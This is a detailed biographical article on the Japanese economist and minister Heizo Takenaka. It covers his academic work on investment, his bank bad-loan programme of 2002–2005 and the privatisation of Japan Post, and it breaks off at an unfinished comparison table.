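# Heizo Takenaka: career as economist, minister, professor and company chairman

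## Education, bank research and academic posts, 1973–2001

Heizo Takenaka (born 3 March 1951) is a Japanese economist who sat in the cabinet throughout Junichiro Koizumi's time as prime minister, from April 2001 to September 2006. He came to office from a professorship at Keio University, without a seat in parliament. He took charge of cleaning up the major banks' bad loans and later of privatising Japan Post, the state postal business, which also ran a very large savings bank and a life insurer. He is now professor emeritus at Keio and director of a Tokyo seminar centre, according to the centre's profile, Academyhills' *Heizo TAKENAKA*. People in Japan still argue over his career, partly because they disagree about the reforms and partly because of what he did afterwards. The Koizumi government widened the use of dispatched workers, whom staffing agencies employ and send to client companies.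 From 2009 to 2022 Takenaka chaired Pasona Group, a large staffing company.

### Hitotsubashi and the Japan Development Bank

Takenaka graduated in economics from Hitotsubashi University in March 1973 and joined the Japan Development Bank the same month. Some accounts say he studied under Ichiro Nakayama, an economist of a much older generation. This is unconfirmed, as neither his official career list (the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications*) nor his university profile (Keio University's *Takenaka, Heizou*) names a teacher.

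The bank was a state lender that made long-term loans for industrial investment. It belonged to a wider system of public lending, the Fiscal Investment and Loan Program. Iwamoto (2001), in *日本の財政投融資* (Japan's Fiscal Investment and Loan Program), dates the program's framework to about 1951. At that time the government held interest rates down and regulated finance heavily, and private lending was underdeveloped. Much of the money for public lending came from household deposits at the post office. Takenaka began his working life at the bank and would later set out to privatise the post office. Private finance had long since developed by 2001, and Iwamoto thought the open question about the development bank was whether its policy purpose still held.

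In April 1977 Takenaka moved to the bank's Research Institute of Capital Formation. In March 1981 he went to the United States as a visiting scholar at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, and in September 1982 he became a senior economist at the Ministry of Finance's Institute of Fiscal and Monetary Policy. It is unclear whether he resigned from the bank in 1981 or went abroad on secondment. LSTA's *Takenaka Professor Heizo Bio* (2024) dates the start of his academic career to 1981, which is consistent with either, and neither the official list nor Keio University's *Career* gives the date he left the bank.

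### The economics of investment

His first major book, *研究開発と設備投資の経済学* (The Economics of Research and Development and Capital Investment), was published in July 1984. It examined why companies in many rich countries cut investment in plant and equipment after the oil crises of the 1970s, while investment by Japanese companies held up better. Takenaka described a vicious circle in the other countries: inflation lowers the return on capital, companies invest less, each worker has less equipment to work with, productivity stagnates, and inflationary pressure builds again. He argued that Japan had experienced this only mildly.

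To explain why, he first tried four standard models of investment on quarterly Japanese data for 1966 to 1981. In a review of *研究開発と設備投資の経済学*, Matsugi (1986) reported that all four fitted closely, with coefficients of determination between 0.975 and 0.995, but tended to predict too little investment in the high-growth years and too much after the oil crisis. Takenaka then turned to a newer model by Andrew Abel of the University of Pennsylvania, which built on "Tobin's q", the ratio of a firm's market value (V) to the cost of replacing its capital (K). In Abel's model, a firm's decision to expand depends on marginal q, roughly dV/dK, which compares the value that one more unit of capital would add with its cost. Marginal q depends on the profits managers expect, and firms respond to it only as fast as the cost and disruption of installing new equipment allow.

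Takenaka estimated that a 1 percent rise in marginal q was accompanied by a 1.42 percent rise in investment in Japan and a 0.57 percent rise in the United States. He attributed the difference to Japanese companies' skill at adjusting and to their long-term aims, such as market share and new products. He also estimated the marginal return on private research spending at 80 to 89 percent, and found that Japan was moving from imported technology to its own.

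Matsugi admired the book and called it one of the main works on Japanese corporate investment, but he had several doubts. The Abel equation fitted less closely than the older ones, at 0.958, and its sample stopped in early 1980. Other theories of how firms behave might produce the same equation. In nearly all the estimates marginal q was higher than average q, which implies that a firm's value rises more than in proportion to its capital, and Matsugi wondered whether that was realistic. His sharpest criticism was of the book's stated aim of relating investment to inflation. He pointed out that the inflation came from oil costs, whereas companies normally invest eagerly when the prices of their own products are rising. These doubts don't overturn the comparison with America, but they make the figure of 1.42 look dependent on the model used.

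The book won the Suntory Prize for Social Sciences and Humanities in 1984, and a second book, on external imbalances, won the Economist Prize in 1987. That July Takenaka became an associate professor of economics at Osaka University. He went back to Harvard as a visiting associate professor in January 1989 and moved to the Institute for International Economics, a Washington think-tank, in September. In April 1990 he joined Keio's Faculty of Policy Management as an associate professor, becoming a full professor in April 1996.

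Osaka University awarded Takenaka a doctorate on 7 April 1994, when he had been at Keio for four years. He earned it by a Japanese route that lets candidates submit a thesis without taking a doctoral course. His thesis, *日本経済の国際化と企業投資* (The Internationalisation of the Japanese Economy and Corporate Investment, 1994), combined Abel's account of investment with a small model of the world economy by Jeffrey Sachs of Harvard. Earlier studies had mostly looked at investment in isolation. In the combined model, a change in one country's investment also affects exchange rates and trade, which in turn affect investment.

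Several of his findings bore on policy. He found that tax changes affected investment more than economists generally supposed. He saw Japanese companies' rush to invest in America after the yen rose in the mid-1980s as a rational business decision, not a political gesture to calm trade disputes. He also found that the investment boom of the late 1980s could not be explained without the abundant cash that companies then held. He forecast that investment would come under pressure for a while, but that the need to replace old equipment would keep it steady and it would drive economic growth. This was too optimistic, and five years later a government council on which he sat was urging companies to get rid of surplus equipment. The examiners praised his handling of expectations and noted that he had treated households rather simply.

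During the 1990s Takenaka also became a public figure. *竹中 平蔵 経済財政大臣*, a short biography from the government-linked research institute RIETI, mentions his television and magazine work and lists his popular books on trade friction with America, whether the Japanese economy could survive, and economics for the general reader.

### The councils of 1998 and 2000

Prime Minister Keizo Obuchi made Takenaka a government adviser through the Economic Strategy Council, which he set up on 24 August 1998. Hirotaro Higuchi, chairman of Asahi Breweries, led the panel of ten business leaders and academics. *The Economic Strategy Council* (1998) lists Takenaka among four university economists and other academics, alongside members including the president of Toyota and the head of the retailer Ito-Yokado. That autumn, the Los Angeles Times' *Prime Minister Unveils Plan to Revitalize Japan* reported that unemployment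 had passed 4 percent, then a record.

The council first addressed the banks, which were losing capital to bad loans and falling share prices. Those short of capital were refusing new loans and calling in old ones, which deepened the slump. In *Recommendations for Short-term Economic Policies* (1998), dated 14 October, the members unanimously urged the government to put several dozen trillion yen of public money into banks it judged viable. They wanted this done at once and the question of managers' responsibility handled separately. Each bank would have to draw up a restructuring plan, and its managers would be held responsible if the bank had not improved within three years. The council also asked for well over ten trillion yen in extra spending and tax cuts. Obuchi promised to have his ministers discuss how to carry out the proposals, according to The Japan Times' *Push banks to accept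 public funds, council urges* (1998).

The final report, *Strategies for Reviving the Japanese Economy* (1999), followed on 26 February. Its members believed that Japan could still grow by slightly over 2 percent a year and could return to that rate around fiscal 2001, provided that the government cleared up the debts of the 1980s and remade much of the economy. They set out three stages:

- around 1999–2000, a concentrated effort to deal with bad loans and surplus capacity, with budgets and interest rates still supporting the economy
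- around 2001–2002, a return to growth, with a neutral budget and low interest rates
- from about 2003, repair of the public finances, with the budget (leaving out interest payments) in balance after roughly ten years

The council projected that if reform stalled, growth would be far below 1 percent a year and long-term public debt would rise from about 110 percent of national output to about 200 percent within a decade.

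The chapter on society and government, *Building "A Competitive Society with Soundness and Creativity" and Preparing Safety Nets*, has drawn less notice than the macroeconomic forecasts but bears more closely on Takenaka's later career. The council wanted a smaller state and flatter income taxes. It also wanted the government to free the dispatch of workers "in principle", so that agencies could send staff to jobs in any field not on a prohibited list. The government already planned to turn the postal business into a public corporation, and the council asked only for a later review of how the mail, savings and insurance businesses were managed. It went further on public lending, raising the possibility of abolishing the Fiscal Investment and Loan Program, by then a pool of more than 450 trillion yen.

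The members paired this with help for people who lost their jobs, mainly a training voucher covering half the cost of a course, up to one million yen, for unemployed people who had spent more than ten years in full-time work. They also proposed longer unemployment benefits for those in training. They wrote that most people would not support competition without such safety nets. It is hard to say how much of the report was Takenaka's, because the council adopted it unanimously and no part carries an individual member's name. Still, he had endorsed freer worker dispatch two years before he became a minister and eight years before he joined a staffing company.

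*A system to match the times*, a 2002 commentary in The Japan Times, treated Koizumi's programme as an extension of the council's work. The commentator admired both, but they clearly overlapped on deregulation and bad loans. Koizumi went much further than the council on the post office.

Takenaka's second appointment came under Obuchi's successor, Yoshiro Mori, whose government created the IT Strategy Council in July 2000. Nobuyuki Idei, the head of Sony, led it. *Members of the IT Strategy Council*, from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, lists Takenaka alongside Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and several broadcasting and telecom executives. In its *Basic IT Strategy* of 27 November 2000, the council aimed to make Japan the world's most advanced IT nation within five years. Its four priorities were very fast networks, rules for electronic commerce, online government and training. In *Japanese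 gov't adopts IT strategy* (2000), Kyodo News gave the target as high-speed internet access for 40 million households.

The council relied largely on competition policy. According to The Japan Times' *State adopts national info tech strategy* (2000), it proposed cheap, constant internet access for everyone within a year, a review of telecom regulation and strict monitoring of the dominant carriers, and suggested that the government might auction radio frequencies. This advice quickly became policy. On 22 January 2001 the government adopted the "e-Japan Strategy", which Mori presented in *ＩＴ革命の推進に向けて* (2001) (Towards the IT Revolution) with the same five-year goal.

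### Japan in 2001

Japan's asset bubble of the late 1980s ended when share prices began to fall in 1990 and land prices followed after peaking in 1991. Governments responded with public works, tax cuts, zero interest rates and public money for banks, but the slump lasted more than ten years, according to a study by APIR, a research institute in Osaka. Many people concluded that the problem was Japan's institutions rather than an ordinary business cycle.

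Kamikawa (2009), in *経済政策提言と小泉政権期の経済政策* (Economic Policy Proposals and Economic Policy under Koizumi), describes a fierce dispute among economists about how to end the "lost decade". Reformers focused on supply and argued that growth would return if capital and workers moved out of failing businesses. Yoshiyasu Ono of Osaka University argued in an LEC interview, *構造改革派に欠ける余剰労働力の有効活用という視点* (What Structural Reformers Lack: Making Use of Surplus Labour), that the problem was instead weak demand, because frightened households were hoarding money. Companies that could not sell their goods then laid off workers, which frightened households into spending even less. If Ono was right, restructuring companies could make the slump worse unless the people laid off had other work to go to.

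The two accounts are partly compatible. In *何が日本の経済成長を止めたのか？* (Why Did Japan Stop Growing?), Hoshi and Kashyap (2011) blamed excessive regulation and bank lending that kept hopeless companies alive, but also mistakes in macroeconomic policy. Takenaka's own council had asked for both stimulus and restructuring in 1998.

Mori stepped down in April 2001. Koizumi, a former posts minister who had long wanted to privatise the post office, won the leadership of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party with heavy support from its local branches. He became prime minister on 26 April. He called his programme of bank clean-up, privatisation, deregulation and spending restraint "structural reform". On the day he took office, he made Takenaka minister for economic and fiscal policy, with responsibility for IT policy.

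In the first of those posts, as minister, Takenaka was responsible for organising the work of the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy, which the government had set up in January 2001. The prime minister chairs the council, where ministers and outside members debate economic policy. The outside members, known as private-sector members, are business people or academics who are not ministers or officials. The prime minister could settle disputes between ministers at the council's meetings, whereas Obuchi's panel could only submit a report and hope that ministries would act on it.

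Takenaka held five cabinet posts, several of them at once. He took over financial services on 30 September 2002. The date is sometimes given as 30 October, which is the date of his plan for the banks' bad loans. He first entered parliament in July 2004, when he was elected to the House of Councillors, the upper house.

| Cabinet post | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Economic and fiscal policy | 26 April 2001 | 31 October 2005 |
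| IT policy | 26 April 2001 | 30 September 2002 |
| Financial services | 30 September 2002 | 27 September 2004 |
| Privatisation of the postal services | 27 September 2004 | 26 September 2006 |
| Internal affairs and communications | 31 October 2005 | 26 September 2006 |

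## The clean-up of the banks' bad loans, 2002–2005

Koizumi inherited his first financial services minister, Hakuo Yanagisawa, from the previous government. Yanagisawa had a good record with weak banks. Hoshi and Ito (2004), in *Financial regulation in Japan*, describe how the commission he chaired in 1998 and 1999 nationalised Nippon Credit Bank over the bank's protests and closed five regional banks. In September 2001 the Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks, published a plan under him to halve non-performing loans within three years. (A loan is non-performing, or bad, when its borrower is bankrupt, is likely to become so, or is not meeting the original terms.)

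### Why Koizumi replaced Yanagisawa

Yanagisawa and Takenaka fell out over whether the banks needed public money. Japanese banks owned large amounts of shares, and share prices fell from mid-2001 into 2002. Hoshi and Ito thought that most banks were severely short of capital once these losses were taken into account. Yanagisawa disagreed. His inspectors found in March 2002 that major banks were under-reporting bad loans and setting aside too little against them, but the agency judged every major bank sound overall, so he saw no case for giving them public money.

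Takenaka, who had supported public money for viable banks when he sat on Obuchi's council, opposed him. The question mattered because a bank takes the loss on a bad loan out of its own capital. A bank with little capital cannot admit its losses without falling below the legal minimum, so it has a strong reason to keep lending to hopeless customers.

At the end of September 2002 Koizumi gave Yanagisawa's post to Takenaka. In a Reuters report carried by Dawn, Koizumi acknowledged concerns that coordination had been "insufficient" and said he wanted the government and the Bank of Japan to deal with the bad loans together. On public money, he said only that he ruled nothing out and would wait for Takenaka's proposals.

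### The Program for Financial Revival

Within a month Takenaka had a plan ready, the Financial Services Agency's *Program for Financial Revival* (2002), which is dated 30 October and often called the Takenaka Plan. The major banks' bad-loan ratio, the share of their lending that was non-performing, had been 8.4 percent in March 2002. The plan's target was to cut it to about half that by the end of fiscal 2004, in March 2005. Regional banks were to have a separate programme.

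The first step was to value loans more strictly. Banks graded their own borrowers, often generously. Matsubayashi (2015), in *The effort to stabilise the financial system in Japan*, gives the example of Mycal, a supermarket chain that went bankrupt in September 2001. Its banks had graded it as a company with some concerns for the future but little chance of insolvency. Banks calculated their reserves by applying past loss rates to these grades, so a generous grade meant a small reserve.

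For large borrowers in the "special attention" category, the agency told the major banks to use discounted cash flow instead. The bank forecasts what the borrower will actually pay each year, reduces later payments to their value today, and sets aside the difference between that total and the loan's value in its books. Here is an illustrative case, ignoring collateral. A bank has lent 100 and expects to get back 20 a year for three years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the payments are worth

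20/1.05 + 20/1.05² + 20/1.05³ ≈ 54

so the bank must set aside about 46. Under a flat 15 percent rule it would have set aside 15.

The reserve this method requires depends on the bank's forecast. If the same bank expected 30 a year, the loan would be worth about 82 and the reserve would fall to 18. The agency's tighter checks on the banks' judgement were therefore important. The agency began making different banks give the same large borrower a consistent grade, pressed them to use independent property valuers, and published the gap between the banks' assessments and its inspectors' findings. Some people feared that discounted cash flow would not suit Japan, where banks lent to a company as a whole, usually against property, and had little practice in forecasting cash flows. Matsubayashi reports that the major banks nevertheless raised their rate of reserves by 20 to 30 percentage points,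 from about 20 percent.

The second step was to count capital more strictly, which caused the fiercest dispute over the plan. The third was to strengthen governance. The agency wanted bank directors to sign statements that their accounts were accurate. It also said it would order changes at banks that had taken public money and missed their targets. If a bank's business deteriorated badly, the agency said it would convert the state's preferred shares into ordinary voting shares.

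Under the program, if a bank ran short of capital, the Bank of Japan would lend to it, the government would inject public money under the existing Deposit Insurance Law, and the bank's managers would have to answer for the failure. In April 2003 the government also set up the Industrial Revitalization Corporation to restructure companies that could still be saved and buy their debts from banks. It supported 41 companies, which together owed about 4 trillion yen. Small firms had a hotline for reporting banks that cut off their credit without good reason.

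### The fight over deferred tax assets

A deferred tax asset is a tax saving that a company expects to make in the future. Japanese banks had many because the tax office usually refused to treat a reserve against a bad loan as a loss until the borrower had failed. Suppose a bank sets aside 100 and the tax rate is 40 percent. The bank pays 40 in tax on that 100 now but expects to get it back later through lower taxes, so it records 40 as an asset, and its capital falls by 60 instead of 100.

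A deferred tax asset is worth something only if the bank later earns enough profit to have a tax bill to reduce. A bank could therefore raise its reported capital by forecasting good profits. Matsubayashi cites UFJ, one of the four largest groups, which lost more than 1 trillion yen in 2001 but forecast profits of 120 billion yen in fiscal 2002 and 330 billion yen the year after. By March 2003 deferred tax assets equalled about 90 percent of capital at UFJ, 88 percent at Mitsui Sumitomo, 63 percent at Mizuho and 47 percent at Mitsubishi Tokyo. Stricter loan valuation made the problem worse, because it led to bigger reserves, which generated more of these assets.

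Takenaka reportedly wanted to limit how much of this the banks could count. In his first weeks he also suggested that no bank was too big to fail, and he appointed a project team whose members had a reputation for wanting to close weak banks and their indebted customers. Share prices fell quickly and politicians in the Liberal Democratic Party revolted. Their objections forced him to delay the draft by a week, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Koizumi Supports Plan to Clean Up Japanese Banks’ Bad-Loan Problem*. The banks, some of which faced bankruptcy under the tighter rule, protested that he was changing the rules midway. Koizumi backed his minister's "basic policy" but told him to settle the details with the ruling parties.

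The banks also made an economic argument, close to Ono's about weak demand. As Dawn reported, the head of Sumitomo Mitsui told an upper house committee that new bad loans were unavoidable while prices and output stayed weak, and the head of Mitsubishi Tokyo asked the government to make sure the plan did not hurt the economy.

Takenaka did not get the cap into the published program, which committed the agency only to "promptly examine" an upper limit and to ask outside auditors to check the assets rigorously. He had already left the financial services post when, according to Sumitomo Mitsui's company history, a limit took effect in March 2006 at 40 percent of core capital, falling to 30 percent in 2007 and 20 percent in 2008.

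Richard Koo of the Nomura Research Institute thought Takenaka was wrong to attack the banks' deferred tax assets at all. He called the plan a "most grotesque mistake" in a FinanceAsia interview, *Capital injections needed to save US banks*. Japanese banks could count five years of expected tax savings as capital, compared with one year in America. Koo said the five-year rule was a hard-won compromise between the finance ministry and the tax office, and encouraged banks to write off bad loans by letting them keep the overpaid tax as capital. His account helps explain why the banks felt cheated, but it does not show that a bank with years of losses would earn enough to use the savings.

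### Resona

The politicians had blocked the cap, but auditors soon limited the expected tax savings that one major bank could count as capital. In February 2003 the accountants' professional body told its members to audit the major banks rigorously. That spring the firm Shin Nihon audited Resona, the country's fifth-largest banking group. According to RIETI, the firm concluded that Resona could count only three years of expected tax savings instead of the five that the guidelines suggested for major banks. The bank's capital ratio came out at 2.07 percent, below the legal minimum of 4 percent for a bank operating only in Japan.

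On 17 May 2003 Koizumi convened the government's financial crisis council and decided that the state should recapitalise the bank. He gave the bank until 30 May to apply (Koizumi, 2003). The Financial Services Agency (2003) set the amount at 1.96 trillion yen, following the council's advice that the bank needed a capital ratio well above 10 percent to reassure depositors and markets. The rescue brought new calls for Takenaka's removal, according to the Taipei Times (2003), though ruling-party politicians generally endorsed it.

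The Japan Times' *Ex-Resona chief blames auditors* (2003) reported that Resona's former president, Yasuhisa Katsuta, told parliament the bank could have cut its risky assets and avoided the bailout if the auditors had warned it by March. Shin Nihon found Resona solvent but short of capital. The Japan Times' *Resona still in dark over profit status* (2003) reported that another auditor, Asahi & Co., told parliament its preliminary audit had found the bank insolvent.

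Resona's shareholders kept their shares because the government used a clause of the Deposit Insurance Law for banks that are short of capital but have not failed. Matsubayashi's figures suggest that Resona only narrowly met that condition. In March 2003 it had about 400 billion yen in deferred tax assets and 366 billion yen in shareholders' equity, so without the tax assets it would have owed more than it owned.

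Five of the bank's top executives resigned, whereas no bank leader had been forced out when major banks took public money in the late 1990s, according to The Washington Times (2003). Takenaka said in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by the Minister for Financial Services* that the state wanted at least two-thirds of the votes because it would need that many to dismiss directors. The bank also had to write down its capital to cover past losses, and it paid no dividend. The Japan Times' *Resona shareholders divided over bailout* (2003) reported that at a shareholders' meeting in June, some excused the group for needing taxpayers' money and others wanted its former executives to take more of the blame.

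According to the Japan Economic Foundation, opposition parties complained of "moral hazard" because investors who keep their shares after a public rescue have less reason to watch what managers do next time. Takenaka replied that a bank with more than 40 trillion yen in assets had fallen far below the minimum, and that the clause was the right one for avoiding a financial crisis. Resona's new managers later announced massive losses, which raised the question of whether the bank had been insolvent all along. Takenaka endorsed the view that the losses came from the new managers' different policies and that the March accounts had been properly audited.

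That is a reasonable legal defence, because the audited accounts did show a solvent bank. It is less convincing as economics, because so much of the bank's capital consisted of predicted tax savings. The government was tougher in November 2003, when inspectors scrutinised the same kind of assets at Ashikaga Bank, a large regional lender. The agency judged Ashikaga insolvent and nationalised it outright, and its shares became worthless.

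### The results

The banks comfortably met the target. The table shows bad loans at city, long-term credit and trust banks in trillions of yen, using Financial Services Agency data. The ratios for the major banks come from a progress report by the Financial Services Agency (2004) and, for 2005, the agency's *Statement by the Minister for Financial Services* (2005).

| End of March | Bankrupt or nearly so | Doubtful | Special attention | Total | Major banks' ratio |
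|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 3.5 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 28.4 | 8.4% |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 11.7 | 20.7 | 7.2% |
| 2004 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 5.2% |
| 2005 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.9% |

Most of the first-year fall in bad loans was in doubtful loans. Special attention loans, which the agency had targeted with the discounted cash flow method, barely changed until after March 2003 and then fell by about three-quarters in two years. The timing is consistent with both the plan and the economic recovery, because a borrower whose business improves can leave the category without the bank doing anything.

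### How much was Takenaka's doing

Hoshi and Ito considered the final program "significantly watered down" and, on paper, not very different from Yanagisawa's. Both plans aimed to halve bad loans in roughly three years, and Yanagisawa had already begun special inspections. They still gave Takenaka a good deal of credit. The new program openly promised public money where necessary, and the agency enforced its rules much more aggressively than before. Bad loans had grown in fiscal 2000 and 2001 and began to fall only after he took over. Writing in 2004, before the final results, Hoshi and Ito judged the agency "far more successful" on bad loans under him.

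Measuring from March 2002 somewhat exaggerates the clean-up's success, because the major banks' bad loans had jumped from 20.0 trillion yen to 28.4 trillion over the previous year. They rose partly because Yanagisawa's inspectors made banks report more of them. The research firm MURC (2003) attributed the first year's decline across all banks largely to faster disposals and the fading of this one-off effect. Loans were still going bad at a steady rate. But even measured from March 2001, the major banks' bad loans had fallen by 62 percent by 2005.

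The effect of the economic recovery is harder to separate from that of Takenaka's policy. Sumitomo Mitsui's history dates the bottom of the slump to January 2002, eight months before Takenaka took over, and attributes the upturn to exports. The Nikkei share index hit its low on 28 April 2003, before the Resona rescue, and held at around 10,000 from August. Rising share prices repaired the banks' capital, and customers repaid their loans as their businesses recovered. Sumitomo Mitsui also took action itself, removing more than 2 trillion yen of bad loans from its books in each of fiscal 2002 and 2003 and another 1.8 trillion in fiscal 2004, which contributed to a loss that year.

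Regional banks offer a rough comparison, since they went through the same recovery without having to meet the halving target. Their bad loans fell by 30 percent between March 2002 and March 2005, compared with 73 percent at the major banks. The gap suggests that the pressure on the major banks mattered, but it probably overstates the effect, because the recovery reached big exporters first and small local firms, the regional banks' main customers, much later.

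Another test is whether the banks ended up with enough capital. In conference slides published by ICRIER (2009), Hoshi subtracts deferred tax assets and an estimate of missing reserves from the banks' official core capital, then compares the result with a benchmark of 3 percent of bank assets. In March 2003 the result was 8.8 trillion yen (24.8 − 10.6 − 5.4), which was 13.6 trillion short of the benchmark. Three years later the banks were 3.7 trillion above it.

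Core capital had grown by 12.5 trillion yen and deferred tax assets had shrunk by 8.3 trillion. But the estimated shortfall in reserves had risen from 5.4 to 8.3 trillion, so on this measure the improvement did not come from stricter loan valuation. The slides put the Takenaka plan first among the things that restored the major banks. According to them, the capital injections of 1998 and 1999 had no lasting effect. Hoshi and Kashyap reached a similar view in 2010. They listed six measures in the plan, noted that some predated Takenaka, and credited the plan with helping to close the capital gap.

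## Postal privatisation and the internal affairs ministry, 2004–2006

Koizumi made Takenaka minister for postal privatisation in late September 2004. Takenaka had already been working on it for a year, alongside the bad-loan programme, and the cabinet had approved the outline of his plan on 10 September.

### The case for and against selling Japan Post

According to Cargill and Scott's *Postal Savings in Japan and Mortgage Markets in the U.S.* (2006), Japan Post had about 25,000 post offices and some 330 trillion yen in assets, roughly 65 percent of national output. Koizumi told the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy that Japan Post had 280,000 full-time staff, about three in ten national civil servants.

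Cargill and Scott set out the economic case for reform. Japan Post paid no significant taxes or deposit insurance premiums and had no capital requirement, so private banks struggled to compete with it. It lent to the government and to public agencies that built infrastructure such as bridges and housing. Taxpayers would have to cover any losses on those loans, and a 2003 study by Doi and Hoshi estimated the losses at 16 percent of national output. In its April 2004 paper, the council called Japan Post's exemptions an "invisible burden" on the public.

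Even Koizumi's main opponent in the 2005 election, Democratic Party of Japan leader Katsuya Okada, accepted much of this. He later wrote that the real problem was 350 trillion yen of household money that the state collected and used inefficiently. Koizumi also had a political motive. Postmasters brought in votes for a rival faction of his party, as the Tokyo think tank Genron NPO pointed out, and privatisation would weaken that faction.

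One economic argument for privatisation, that it would cut off money to wasteful public bodies, was weaker than it looked. In April 2001 the government had already ended the rule that made the post office deposit its savings with a finance ministry fund. Japan Post still bought the bonds that paid for the state's lending programme, but under an agreement between ministries that ran only until fiscal 2007. The government could arguably have cut off this money by letting the agreement lapse, although a state-owned savings bank might have kept buying the bonds anyway.

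Opponents worried most about jobs and rural services. Taro Aso, the internal affairs minister until October 2005, accepted privatisation but insisted that the new companies be viable, that the government protect the staff and that people in the countryside keep their post offices. Cargill and Scott reported a different concern, that savers would still expect the state to rescue the new bank, which would leave it "privatized" in name only. Opponents were also less well prepared, according to Nishigaki, an academic who surveyed the debate. Supporters had been working through the details in study groups since 1999.

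### How Takenaka drew up the plan

A 1998 law ruled out privatisation and required the government to turn the postal business into a public corporation, which it did in April 2003. That September, Koizumi won re-election as party leader on a promise to privatise the corporation in 2007, and he asked Takenaka to prepare the plan through the council. Mamoru Maekawa, a former Cabinet Office official, describes what happened next in a series for the office's research institute, beginning with Maekawa (2024), *司令塔としての経済財政諮問会議（8）* (The Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy as Command Post).

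On 3 October 2003 Takenaka gave the council five principles for privatisation: it should stimulate the economy, fit in with the rest of structural reform, keep services convenient, use the existing network and take proper account of jobs. He told the members that they would never succeed if they refused to accept anything but the best, and ended by admitting that it was "a little pushy" to treat the principles as agreed.

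In November he presented ten issues for discussion, then kept the subject off the council's agenda for about four months. He believed that debate alone would not produce a workable plan, because hardly any experts could discuss postal reform in detail. As with the bad loans, he gathered about ten officials and specialists to write one, and he expected the council to authorise it. In January 2004 Koizumi approved three conditions that Takenaka considered essential:

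- the mail, savings, insurance and other businesses would become separate companies
- the companies would obey the same laws as their private competitors
- a monitoring body would balance the companies' commercial freedom against fair competition

When the council returned to the subject in March, Takenaka made it discuss what post offices should do before how to organise them. Maekawa thinks this was wise, because talk of reorganisation tends to bring out vested interests first. On 26 April the government set up a preparation office under the prime minister, outside the ministry that supervised Japan Post.

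The council's paper of the same date left the most contentious details for later. Genron NPO complained that the government was deliberately keeping these details out of the House of Councillors election in July. Takenaka stood in that election's national constituency and won about 720,000 personal votes, the most of any Liberal Democratic Party candidate there. Voters in this constituency can choose a party or a named candidate, and each party's seats go to its candidates with the most personal votes. The result gave Takenaka his own mandate, but his voters had not yet seen the design of the new companies.

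Takenaka and Aso argued over that design through the summer. On 6 August the council was still deadlocked after an hour, so it paused while the two men negotiated in another room. They returned half an hour later with an agreed outline. Aso presented it to the council, and the two men held a joint press conference. A draft on 31 August still had nine unsettled points, which they resolved within a week.

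The council discussed the post office for just under 900 minutes over 20 sessions, which Maekawa says was more time than it gave any other subject under Koizumi. The council published minutes with the speakers' names within three working days. Maekawa insists that members challenged Takenaka's draft rather than simply approving it, and that Takenaka had to answer them and occasionally change it. He thinks Aso helped the plan succeed by voicing the postal workers' objections in public, which made the outcome easier for them to accept.

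Maekawa is a sympathetic witness, since he ran a related reform in the same office, but his account suggests that the debate had limits. All three conditions that Koizumi had approved in January were still in the plan in September. The council seems to have influenced the details and public acceptance more than the basic design.

In an assessment reprinted in ESR, the research institute's journal, the political scientist Shin Sato argued that Takenaka and the four private-sector members led the council's discussions and bypassed the ruling party's usual approval process. Bypassing the party could work for a budget guideline, but privatisation needed new laws, and Koizumi needed his party's votes to pass them.

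### The new companies

Under the plan, a holding company would own four businesses: the mail, the post office counters, a savings bank and a life insurer. The state would at first own all of the holding company and would always keep more than a third. The holding company would keep the mail and the counters but sell all its shares in the bank and the insurer by 2017. It could buy shares back afterwards, which gave sceptics another reason to doubt that the separation would last.

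Employees would no longer be civil servants. The new bank would pay tax and deposit insurance premiums, and for the time being it could accept no more than 10 million yen from each saver. A separate public body would take over existing accounts and policies, which the state would continue to guarantee.

### The votes of 2005

The government submitted six bills in April 2005. They passed the lower house on 5 July by only five votes. The ruling coalition had a comfortable majority there, but 37 Liberal Democrats voted against the bills and another 14 abstained or stayed away, according to The Japan Times' *Postal privatization bills squeak by Lower House* (2005). The upper house rejected the bills on 8 August, when 30 Liberal Democrats voted against them or did not vote, according to JURIST's *Japanese lawmakers reject postal reform bills, PM dissolves parliament* (2005).

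| Date in 2005 | House | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Lower | 233 | 228 | Passed |
| 8 August | Upper | 108 | 125 | Rejected |
| 11 October | Lower | 338 | 138 | Passed |
| 14 October | Upper | 134 | 100 | Passed |

A prime minister cannot dissolve the upper house, so Koizumi dissolved the lower house, which had passed the bills, and called an election for 11 September. His party refused to endorse the 37 rebels. It won 296 seats, up from 212, and the coalition's total of 327 was more than two-thirds of the house, as the Japan Economic Foundation reported. That majority allowed the lower house to override the upper house.

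Koizumi's cabinet then resubmitted the bills with few changes, mainly a six-month delay that moved the start to October 2007. The bills passed the lower house (Post & Parcel, *Postal privatization bills pass Japan's lower house*) and then the final vote (China Daily, 2005). According to JILPT's *Postal Bills Pass Lower House*, most of the Liberal Democrats who had opposed the bills now supported them because they saw no advantage in holding out after such a result. Koizumi (2005), in *Bill related to the privatization of the postal services is enacted*, called their passage "nothing short of a miracle in the world of politics".

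Takenaka designed the policy, but Koizumi got it through parliament. Maekawa says Takenaka was not good at dealing with the party and left much of that work to his deputies. Koizumi repeatedly ordered party leaders to accept the plan unchanged, and risked his government on it when they could not secure enough votes.

### Japan Post after 2007

Japan Post became a group of companies on 1 October 2007, but later governments changed the plan. The Democratic Party took power in 2009 and backed a law that suspended the share sales. In 2012 parliament merged the mail and counter companies and required post offices to provide basic savings and insurance services nationwide. It also replaced the 2017 deadline for selling the bank and the insurer with a duty to sell "as early as possible". The holding company, the bank and the insurer all listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange in November 2015, according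 to Japan Post Holdings' 2026 securities report.

On 19 June 2026 parliament gave up the aim of a full sale for the foreseeable future. The holding company must now keep more than a third of both the bank and the insurer, and the government will pay about 65 billion yen a year from fiscal 2027 to preserve the post office network, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Postal Privatization Revision Clears Diet*. The government must also consider merging the holding company with the mail and counter company within two years, according to JCR's *Amended Act on Fiscal Measures, Etc. for JAPAN POST HD* (2026).

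The table compares the original plan with recent figures from Japan Post Holdings' *General Stock Information*, Japan Post Bank and the internal affairs ministry's 2026 white paper.

| Stake | Plan of 2005 | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
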